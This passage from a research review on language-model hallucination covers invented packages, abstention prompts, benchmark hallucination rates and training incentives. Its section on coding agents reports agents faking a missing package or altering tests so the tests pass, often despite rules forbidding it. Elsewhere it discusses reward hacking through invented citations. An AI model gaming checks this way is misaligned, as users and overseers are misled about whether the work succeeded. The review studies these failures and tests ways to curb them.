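- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, where the default setting draws one at random.

With the default setting, models invented 29.7% of the packages they recommended, averaged across models and languages. Retrieval lowered this to 18.1%, while self-refinement and greedy decoding each lowered it to 25.6%.

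The effect of retrieval varied widely by language. It lowered the average rate by 10.7 points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points for JavaScript, where seven of the eight models did worse. Djire and colleagues suspect the JavaScript index or the search settings, but did not establish the cause. They report in the abstract that retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but their detailed results show a reduction in 24, and the lowest rate of any method in 19.

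The other four defences adjust the token probabilities in more complicated ways. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that a stronger model rates much more highly than a weaker one. DoLa similarly compares the early and late layers of a single model, and a variant called ALCD does so only at selected tokens. Nudging takes a token from a second model whenever the first model's confidence is low. Nudging worked best for JavaScript overall, but none of the four was reliable. DoLa raised the average rate of invented names to 38.0%, and the smallest DeepSeek model invented more than 80% of the names in every language when using it.

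Self-refinement was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages, but it helped other models less consistently. It also helped less reliably when the models wrote complete programs instead of lists. In complete programs, it increased the number of both real and invented packages.

#### Standard-library modules counted as inventions

The figures above include the correction for built-in modules, which affects some methods more than others. For Python, it lowers the rate by only 2.8 points with retrieval, probably because the packages that retrieval adds to the prompt come from the registry. For Ruby, it changes the rate by at most 2.5 points with any method.

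The correction can change which method looks better. Before the correction, greedy decoding appears to beat self-refinement on Python, with 27.4% of names invented compared with 28.4%, but after it, self-refinement is slightly ahead, at 19.0% compared with 19.3%.

Churilov found no standard-library modules among the names he had counted as invented, but earlier versions of his paper did count many correct import names as inventions. Some real packages are installed under one name and imported under another. Programmers install PyYAML, for example, but write "import yaml". Removing these and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

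#### Whether the remaining packages are useful

For their usefulness score, Djire and colleagues gave each task a reference set, made up of the package behind the task and the packages with the most similar descriptions. They then calculated two quantities:

precision = recommended packages in the reference set ÷ all recommended packages

recall = recommended packages in the reference set ÷ all packages in the reference set

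The score combines them:

usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a model recommends four packages, and two of them are in a reference set of five. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4, and the F1 score is about 0.44. An invented package lowers precision, and a very short list tends to lower recall.

Greedy decoding had the highest usefulness score under all five versions of the reference set, followed by self-refinement. Djire and colleagues appear not to have scored retrieval this way, but their Python counts allow a rough comparison. Compared with the default setting, retrieval removed about 65% of the invented names and 12% of the real ones, while greedy decoding removed about 53% of the invented names and 36% of the real ones.

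The score is only a rough guide, because two packages with different descriptions can solve the same problem. It also depends heavily on the size of the reference set. Average recall was 23.4% when the set contained only the original package and 2.7% when it contained ten packages.

### When the request names a package that does not exist

In these experiments, the model invented the name, but the user can also supply a made-up name, as with false citations. The request then has a false premise, and the right response is to point out that the package doesn't exist.

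Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as stated. Some named nonexistent packages or features, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. They added 91 similar but solvable requests to check whether models refused too much. They tested 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the answers. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

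One request read, in part, "I'm on a deadline and need to use the npm package dotenv-vault-lite". No such package existed, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, example code, a set of options and a security tip.

The model fabricated answers to 94% of all requests for nonexistent npm packages, 87% for Rust packages and 63% for Python packages. The rate was only 14% for misspelled names of real packages, probably because the model could recognise the intended name.

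Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks than nonexistent packages. On theoretically impossible tasks, the failure rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. On nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. MiniMax-M3, the best model overall, still went along with half of the requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages. The smaller models ran in a compressed form and the largest did not, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

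Dasu and colleagues varied only the framing of the request and did not test a warning or an instruction to refuse. Models failed on 64% of the requests that asked for an example "for our internal docs" and on 43% of those from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one framing, so differences between the tasks may account for part of the gap.

In 19% of the failures, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. An instruction to stop at that point might prevent some of these failures, but 66% of all failures came with no warning. The models were rarely too cautious in this test, wrongly refusing only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests.

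Djire and colleagues found a similar weakness when they told their eight small models to install and use packages with invented names. For Gemma 3 4B, the share of invented packages in JavaScript answers rose from 14.6% to 88.6%. The abstract reports an increase of up to 45 points, but the conclusion reports 58.1, which matches Gemma 3 4B's average across the four languages.

Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest fabrication rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B's rate on Python fell from 77.2% to 11.4%. Greedy decoding hardly helped, because it makes the model choose the most probable name, which is likely to be one already in the prompt.

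### Agents that cannot install a package

A coding agent is a model that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Besides inventing a package name, it can write a fake package to replace a missing one. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) tested this with projects that needed a package the agents could not legitimately obtain. In one project, the package was supposed to be on a company server that the agents could not reach. The project's tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests.

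The first experiments used SetupX, an existing agent system, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus. Without a rule, the agent cheated in this way in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that banned writing or imitating a missing package and gave the alternative of reporting "that the environment cannot be configured".

With this rule, the agent still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. It reported the problem in only five and ran out of steps in the other four. The rule had even less effect when it was in the project's documentation. The agent then cheated in 21 of 24 runs, and in many of them it never opened the file.

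In some runs the agent mentioned the rule just before breaking it. In one run it wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Matter cautions that such notes don't necessarily show why an agent acted as it did.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test different instructions separately. Each figure below is the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent cheated:

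| What the agent received | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that names fake packages | 14 | 3 |
| The specific policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
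| The direct rule, the reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a policy. A specific rule alone stopped most of GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating, but Qwen3.5 Plus also needed either a way to report the problem or the rule directly in its prompt. With only the rule in its prompt, Qwen3.5 Plus stopped cheating in 13 runs but kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. When it also had the reporting tool and the automatic stop, it reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs.

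These gains brought no visible drawbacks on a similar project that the agents could set up properly. They completed it in all eight runs under every condition and never reported a problem that wasn't there.

When Matter added the most successful combination to the prompt of Repo2Run, another existing system, the agent still cheated in all 16 runs. The agent stopped cheating only after Matter changed how it issued commands and replaced the original prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests. A ban can therefore fail because the rest of the prompt encourages the banned behaviour. Each result comes from 16 runs on two projects, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

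### Invented functions and parameters

Models also invent parts of packages that exist. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 used "BlockingQueue.shutdownNow" in a solvable Java task. BlockingQueue is in Java's standard library, but it has no shutdownNow function. A check that only looks up package names would miss this error.

Running the code often reveals invented packages, functions and parameters. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) lists the typical Python errors: a missing library causes a "module not found" error, an invented function causes an attribute or import error, and an invented parameter causes a type error. Python usually raises the errors for functions and parameters only when it reaches the line in question, so a test has to run that line.

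Functions also change after a model's training ends. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. They asked 11 mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, to write a short program for each changed function. The prompt always described the change, and in one condition it also included the full documentation.

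With only the description, 74.64% of the programs used the change at least partly, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the runtime failures.

Ashik and colleagues also tested prompts that asked the model to reason before writing or to check its code afterwards. The checking prompt banned "unsupported or invented arguments" (values passed to a function). With these prompts, the share of programs that ran rose by about 11 percentage points, and the check contributed more than the reasoning. The ban was one of four items on the checklist, so its own effect is unknown.

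*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a program that compares generated code with a library's documentation, without running the code or relying on a model's judgement. The program outperformed language models acting as judges and raised fewer false alarms.

Running the code would not catch every failure. Dasu and colleagues estimate that 47% of the failures in their benchmark would cause an error during installation, import or compilation. In another 43%, the code could run normally because the false claim was only in the comments or the explanation. A fake package can also make the tests pass, as Matter's agents show.

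For packages, the check also has to come before installation, because installing a malicious package can be enough to run the attacker's code. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model's output as the model writes it, aiming to rule out nonexistent names. *YUL* (2026) checks the file that lists a project's packages before the agent runs an installation command. It also describes an earlier tool that inspects Python installation commands and blocked 10 of 11 test attacks.

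A recommended package can pass a registry lookup and still be the wrong one. One model in the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues recommended "pywfm" for reading oscilloscope files. PyPI has a package called pywfm, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

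## What does permission to say "I don't know" gain and cost?

Telling a model to abstain when evidence is missing can remove nearly all of its unsupported answers, at least in a small test of older OpenAI models. It also makes models decline some questions they could have answered. How many is uncertain because the test had only ten answerable questions.

A prompt can address uncertainty in several ways:

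- A bare ban tells the model not to hallucinate or make things up.
- Permission to abstain gives the model an alternative, such as writing "I don't know".
- A confidence threshold sets how sure the model has to be before it answers.
- A demand for brevity or certainty asks for a short or confident answer. Users may not mean this as an instruction about accuracy, but it can discourage a model from expressing doubt.

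An instruction that only bans fabrication doesn't specify what the model should do when it has no answer. With Matter's coding agents, a general policy against cheating had no effect until the agents could also report the problem, and then it helped only one of the two models. This is only indirect evidence about factual questions.

Anthropic's developers' guide recommends letting a model say it doesn't know. Anthropic writes there that this "simple technique can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. In the guide's example, the developer also gives the model a sentence to use if a report lacks the necessary information: "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Anthropic warns that its techniques don't eliminate hallucinations entirely.

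### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three OpenAI models 50 questions with accompanying context. For ten questions, the context contained the answer. For the other 40 the model was supposed to abstain, and there were ten of each kind:

- The context was empty or did not contain the answer.
- Two sources gave contradictory answers.
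- The context was on the right topic but lacked the answer.
- The question was unanswerable, and the prompt demanded a confident answer.

The models answered once with an ordinary prompt and once with a standing instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. Converted from percentages to numbers of questions, the results were:

| Model | Hallucinations, ordinary prompt | Hallucinations, abstention instruction | Abstentions, ordinary prompt | Abstentions, abstention instruction |
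|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25 | 3 | 15 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 0 | 21 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 25 | 41 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each abstained on all 40 questions that called for it and on one of the ten they could have answered. The 10% rate of needless abstention that Hintsanen reports comes from only that one question. With a sample of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The perfect score on the other 40 questions is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

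GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the three, followed the instruction less reliably. It answered two questions it should have declined and got one answerable question wrong.

The instruction made the most difference when sources conflicted. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten of these questions with the ordinary prompt and none with the instruction. Hintsanen scores abstention as the correct response here, but many users would rather hear that the two sources disagree than get a plain refusal.

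A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and left the context empty. With the ordinary prompt, all three models answered every question. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62.

Hintsanen counts every answer in this test as a hallucination, even a true one, because no evidence was available. The result therefore shows how well the models obeyed the instruction, not how many errors it prevented. It also suggests that the instruction can suppress many correct answers outside document-based work. GPT-4o could probably have answered some of the 100 questions correctly from its parametric knowledge, but it answered none. An instruction based on what the model knows, rather than on the available evidence, might have suppressed fewer correct answers, but Hintsanen did not vary the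 wording.

#### Adding an automatic check

Hintsanen also tested a check that does not depend on the model's willingness to abstain. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1. Agreement (A) measures how often three separately generated answers match. Stability (P) measures how similar the answer remains when the question is rephrased. Coverage of the context (C) is the share of the answer's main words that can be found in the supplied text. The check withholds an answer if the following score is above 0.55:

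support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

This check never withheld an answer to an answerable question, but it left hallucination rates of 18% to 24%. It failed mainly when sources conflicted. A model that always picks the same source gives consistent answers that share words with the context. On questions with conflicting sources, the two GPT-4o models' answers scored at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for coverage. Even these minimums give a deficit of about 0.54, just low enough to pass.

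Combining the check with the instruction added nothing for the GPT-4o models in the 50-question test, and reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucinations only from three to two. It helped much more on the TruthfulQA questions, where it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's abstentions from 62 to 100. The combination needs about 22 model calls per question, so it makes most sense for a model that follows instructions poorly or for work where errors have serious consequences.

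### A caution about invented medical details

A user's question can contain a false detail that the model should challenge. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether six models would do so by planting imaginary syndromes and fabricated laboratory tests in clinical cases and asking the models to interpret them. Medical Economics (2025) reports hallucination rates of 50% to 82.7% under default settings. The models often gave confident explanations of the invented details.

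GPT-4o did best, going wrong in 53% of cases. Adding a one-line caution to the prompt reduced this to 23%. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, Mount Sinai's statement on the study, proposes building tools that can spot dubious input and keeping human oversight.

The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases with the standard prompt and 7.67% with the caution. Its default rate was higher than GPT-4o's, but the caution removed about 88% of its hallucinations, compared with 57% of GPT-4o's. This may be because newer models follow such instructions more closely, which would also fit the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o in Hintsanen's test.

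These rates cover only responses to invented details, so they don't measure whether the caution also led the models to treat genuine details, such as a rare syndrome or an unfamiliar test, as doubtful. A doctor would need to know both rates before adding the caution to every prompt.

Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study in which models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests, even though they had the information to do so. Additional training improved their responses. A prompt that encourages the model to object could also help with such errors, without adding medical knowledge.

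### Demands for certainty or brevity

Ten of Hintsanen's unanswerable questions came with a demand for confidence. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o-mini answered five of them. The totals imply that it answered only one of the ten whose context was empty or lacked the answer. The two groups contained different questions, and a gap of four questions could be due to chance. With the abstention instruction, both GPT-4o models declined all ten questions despite the demand for confidence, so an explicit instruction to abstain can override pressure to sound certain.

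The evidence on brevity is more anecdotal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew and to give just the number "with no commentary". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1.

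Both prompts allowed the model to abstain, but they specified a format with no obvious place for "I don't know". The second also prevented the model from spelling out the word in its answer and counting the letters. Kalai and colleagues did not compare these prompts with longer versions, so we can't tell from their examples how much the demand for brevity contributed.

Asking for short answers could also reduce errors, since Naboulsi's request for longer answers increased fabrication. But a short answer has less room for a warning. A user who wants short answers can partly avoid this problem by allowing "unknown" as a response.

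### How sure is sure enough?

An instruction to answer "if you know" does not specify how certain the model should be. A model that is 60% confident might reasonably answer a trivia question but decline a question about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech propose stating the required confidence, *t*, and the scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points.

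Suppose the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile if this is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives:

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* > 0

The left side simplifies to *p* − *t*, so the model should answer exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, where wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, the same guess is worth 0.6. The next table gives the expected score for other combinations:

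| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading (*t* = 0) | *t* = 0.5, error costs 1 | *t* = 0.75, error costs 3 | *t* = 0.9, error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Ordinary grading rewards guessing over saying "I don't know" whenever the model's confidence is above zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess. If a model is told to answer only above a certain confidence, raising that threshold prevents more errors but also removes more correct answers. For example, suppose a model is 80% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions, and that confidence is accurate. With a threshold of 90%, it would answer none of them, which prevents 20 errors but loses 80 correct answers.

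Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, the model should again answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this scoring. It asks for three facts about a person or thing, and gives one point for each correct fact or one point in total for abstaining. A model that recognises the subject should therefore answer if it expects to get more than one fact right, which means its average confidence must be above a third.

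Stating the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, a harsh penalty will favor a model that often abstains and a mild one will favor a model that often guesses, even if both can answer the same questions correctly. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can adapt to either.

The mathematics shows what a model should do, but actual models may not do it. Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour *behavioural calibration* and leave open whether existing models have it. Researchers can check by asking a model the same questions with several thresholds. A behaviourally calibrated model would abstain more as the threshold rose, and at a threshold of 0.75, at least three quarters of the answers it gave would be right. This tests the model's decisions directly, without asking it to state a probability.

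A model's confidence also needs to match its accuracy. A model that behaves as though it were 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A stricter threshold might compensate for consistent overconfidence but would not help a model whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

### How often current models guess

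Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark covering fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

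The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

The published rates from October and November 2026 range widely:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
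| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported the 11% in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists high reasoning effort for that round of results. The same model's rate is 4% at medium effort, so the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, may affect how often it guesses.

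A model that knows little can still have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model that gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 10%, because it answered 8 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. But 8 of the 28 answers it gave, or 29%, are false.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows the opposite pattern. It has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions, and it is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is about 57% of the 21% it does not get right, a rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, less than half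 the share for the cautious model in the example.

A net score calculated this way is the threshold rule with *t* = 0.5, because a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds. Answering at 60% confidence therefore raises the expected score, but that may be too little confidence for medical or legal questions. Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

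The hallucination rates that developers report for their own models can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later that day. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. These rates are not comparable with the 59% from Artificial Analysis, which measured a different model with a different test.

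When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Google's models have since changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributes part of that model's overall improvement to fewer hallucinations. The newer version of the benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the two rates are not exactly comparable, but the drop is probably too large for the change in questions to explain. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing before a user writes any instruction.

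## Why does training leave models inclined to invent?

Ordinary training encourages fabrication in two ways. Learning to predict text leads a base model to make plausible guesses where it lacks facts, and post-training makes the model much more likely to answer and to cite sources. A mathematical argument supports the first claim, and comparisons of the same models at different stages of training support the second. It is less clear whether post-trained models fabricate because training rewarded answers that look well sourced or because it taught them to do what users ask.

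### Writing valid text and judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every text and can accept those above some threshold. Their main theorem shows that a base model that judges badly must also write errors, as long as its probabilities roughly match how often things appear in the training text.

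The theorem uses these quantities:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of texts in each.
- *err* is the probability that the model writes a text from *E*.
- *err*ᵢᵢᵥ (for "is it valid") is the model's error rate on a judging test. Half of the test consists of valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked uniformly at random. The model accepts a text if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|.
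- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

For any base model trained on error-free text:

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*ᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

The proof treats two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability of more than 1 ÷ |*E*|. The error makes up only 1 ÷ (2|*E*|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *err*ᵢᵢᵥ. If the model rejects a valid text, it gave that text too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other rejected texts. The valid texts among them can have a total probability of at most |*V*| ÷ |*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

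For a small example, suppose the training distribution contains the birthdays of ten people, all mentioned equally often. There are 3,650 possible statements, of which 10 are valid and 3,640 are errors. The model has learned eight of the birthdays but never saw the other two, so for those two people it gives every date the same probability, 0.1 ÷ 365. That is just below the threshold of 1 ÷ 3,640, and the model rejects both of the true dates. Each makes up 5% of the judging test, so *err*ᵢᵢᵥ is 0.1. The model accepts the eight birthdays it knows, with a total probability of 0.8 that matches the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is then:

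*err* ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 10 ÷ 3,640 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is about 0.199, because a fifth of its statements are about the two unknown birthdays and it gets nearly all of those wrong.

The model could avoid every error by never mentioning those two people. It would then give the eight known birthdays a total probability of 1 instead of 0.8, which raises δ to 0.2 and pushes the bound below zero. Training to predict text discourages this because it penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, the model could lower its penalty just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts up or down. A model that has finished learning should therefore have a small δ. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, since the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

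The theorem assumes error-free training text, so cleaning the data would not be enough to stop a base model from inventing. Adding examples of "I don't know" would not be enough either, since the theorem allows for any number of them.

Although some researchers have concluded from such results that hallucination is inevitable, Kalai and colleagues argue that models can avoid it by abstaining. Their example is a program that looks up the answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. The bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can move a model away from calibration.

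Another objection, raised in *Innovation* (2026), is that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even something true. The newer version largely avoids this problem, because *E* can be the set of texts that contain falsehoods.

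### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Its error rate on such arbitrary facts depends on how many are missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, using the share of examples that appear exactly once to approximate the chance that the next example will be new.

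If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays it saw once indicate how many others it never saw, but they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The full theorem subtracts several corrections from this share, called the singleton rate (*sr*). With *N* training examples and at least *m* wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

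*err* ≥ *sr* − 2 ÷ *m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million. The rule of thumb is therefore accurate only for very large collections of facts.

Invented references do not fit this explanation well. Authors publicise their work, so a paper's details usually appear in several places, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest instead that models invent references because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Niimi's results are consistent with this, because GPT-4.1 recalled full records accurately only for heavily cited papers, so a few mentions are apparently not enough. The general bound still applies to references, but predicting how many a model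 will invent requires first measuring how badly the model judges them.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to abstain, but ordinary grading favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini attempts almost every question and gets more than three quarters of the set wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

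They also tested what happens to a model's score when someone adds a simple remedy. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. The net score in this table subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Net score, no check | Net score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
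| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered all the models' accuracy but raised their net scores. A developer who cares most about accuracy rankings would therefore reject the check, even though it prevents many errors.

In a further test, the prompts stated how much credit a model would earn for abstaining. All four models abstained more as this credit rose, so they can at least partly adjust to a stated threshold. But they were still badly overconfident. When an error lost the equivalent of three or nine points, every model scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if it had never answered.

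These experiments show that accuracy rankings favour guessing, but they do not show how much of any model's guessing the rankings have caused. Developers can act against this incentive, as Google seems to have done between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4.

### Answers that look well sourced

Naboulsi tests the more specific idea that post-training rewards the appearance of scholarship. This would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal would be a well-sourced answer, and the stand-in an answer that looks well sourced. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to a judge who does not check it.

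To test this idea, Naboulsi compared three families of open models at each stage of training. The middle columns give the share of answers with at least one citation, across all four prompts. The last column gives the odds of a fabrication relative to the base model:

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B | Odds of a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 1 |
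| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 10.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 17.1 |
| Final model | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% | 17.0 |

On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers containing a fabrication rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final models. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, when the models also began to cite much more often.

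The reward account does not easily explain this timing, because no judge scores what a model writes during supervised fine-tuning. The example answers could have the same effect without any reward. They nearly always answer the question, so a model that imitates them may learn to answer whether or not it has the facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a related finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates but later raised them.

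The experiment found no clear sign that fabrication rose more for obscure works than for well-known ones. Naboulsi had predicted that it would, because a model can rarely recall the right citation for an obscure work but could still please a careless judge. At each stage, the odds of a fabrication rose by an estimated 9% more for obscure works, a difference that could be due to chance. With twelve models, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated increase was then slightly larger for well-known works. In this larger set, the fabrication rate for obscure works rose from 8.1% to 44.8%. Post-training thus seems to increase fabrication broadly, including on questions about famous works.

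*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) covers the same versions of Tülu 3 8B but counts confident errors instead of invented citations. After reinforcement learning, the last stage, the rate of confident errors was 3.83%, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% higher than after preference optimisation. This stage may make a model more certain of its wrong answers without making it invent more citations.

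#### A judge that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a deliberately naive judge, a simple statistical model trained on 14,400 answers from the Tülu models, to see which answers it would reward. Its inputs were the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, and how plausible the names of authors and journals looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi then ran it on 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the finished assistant.

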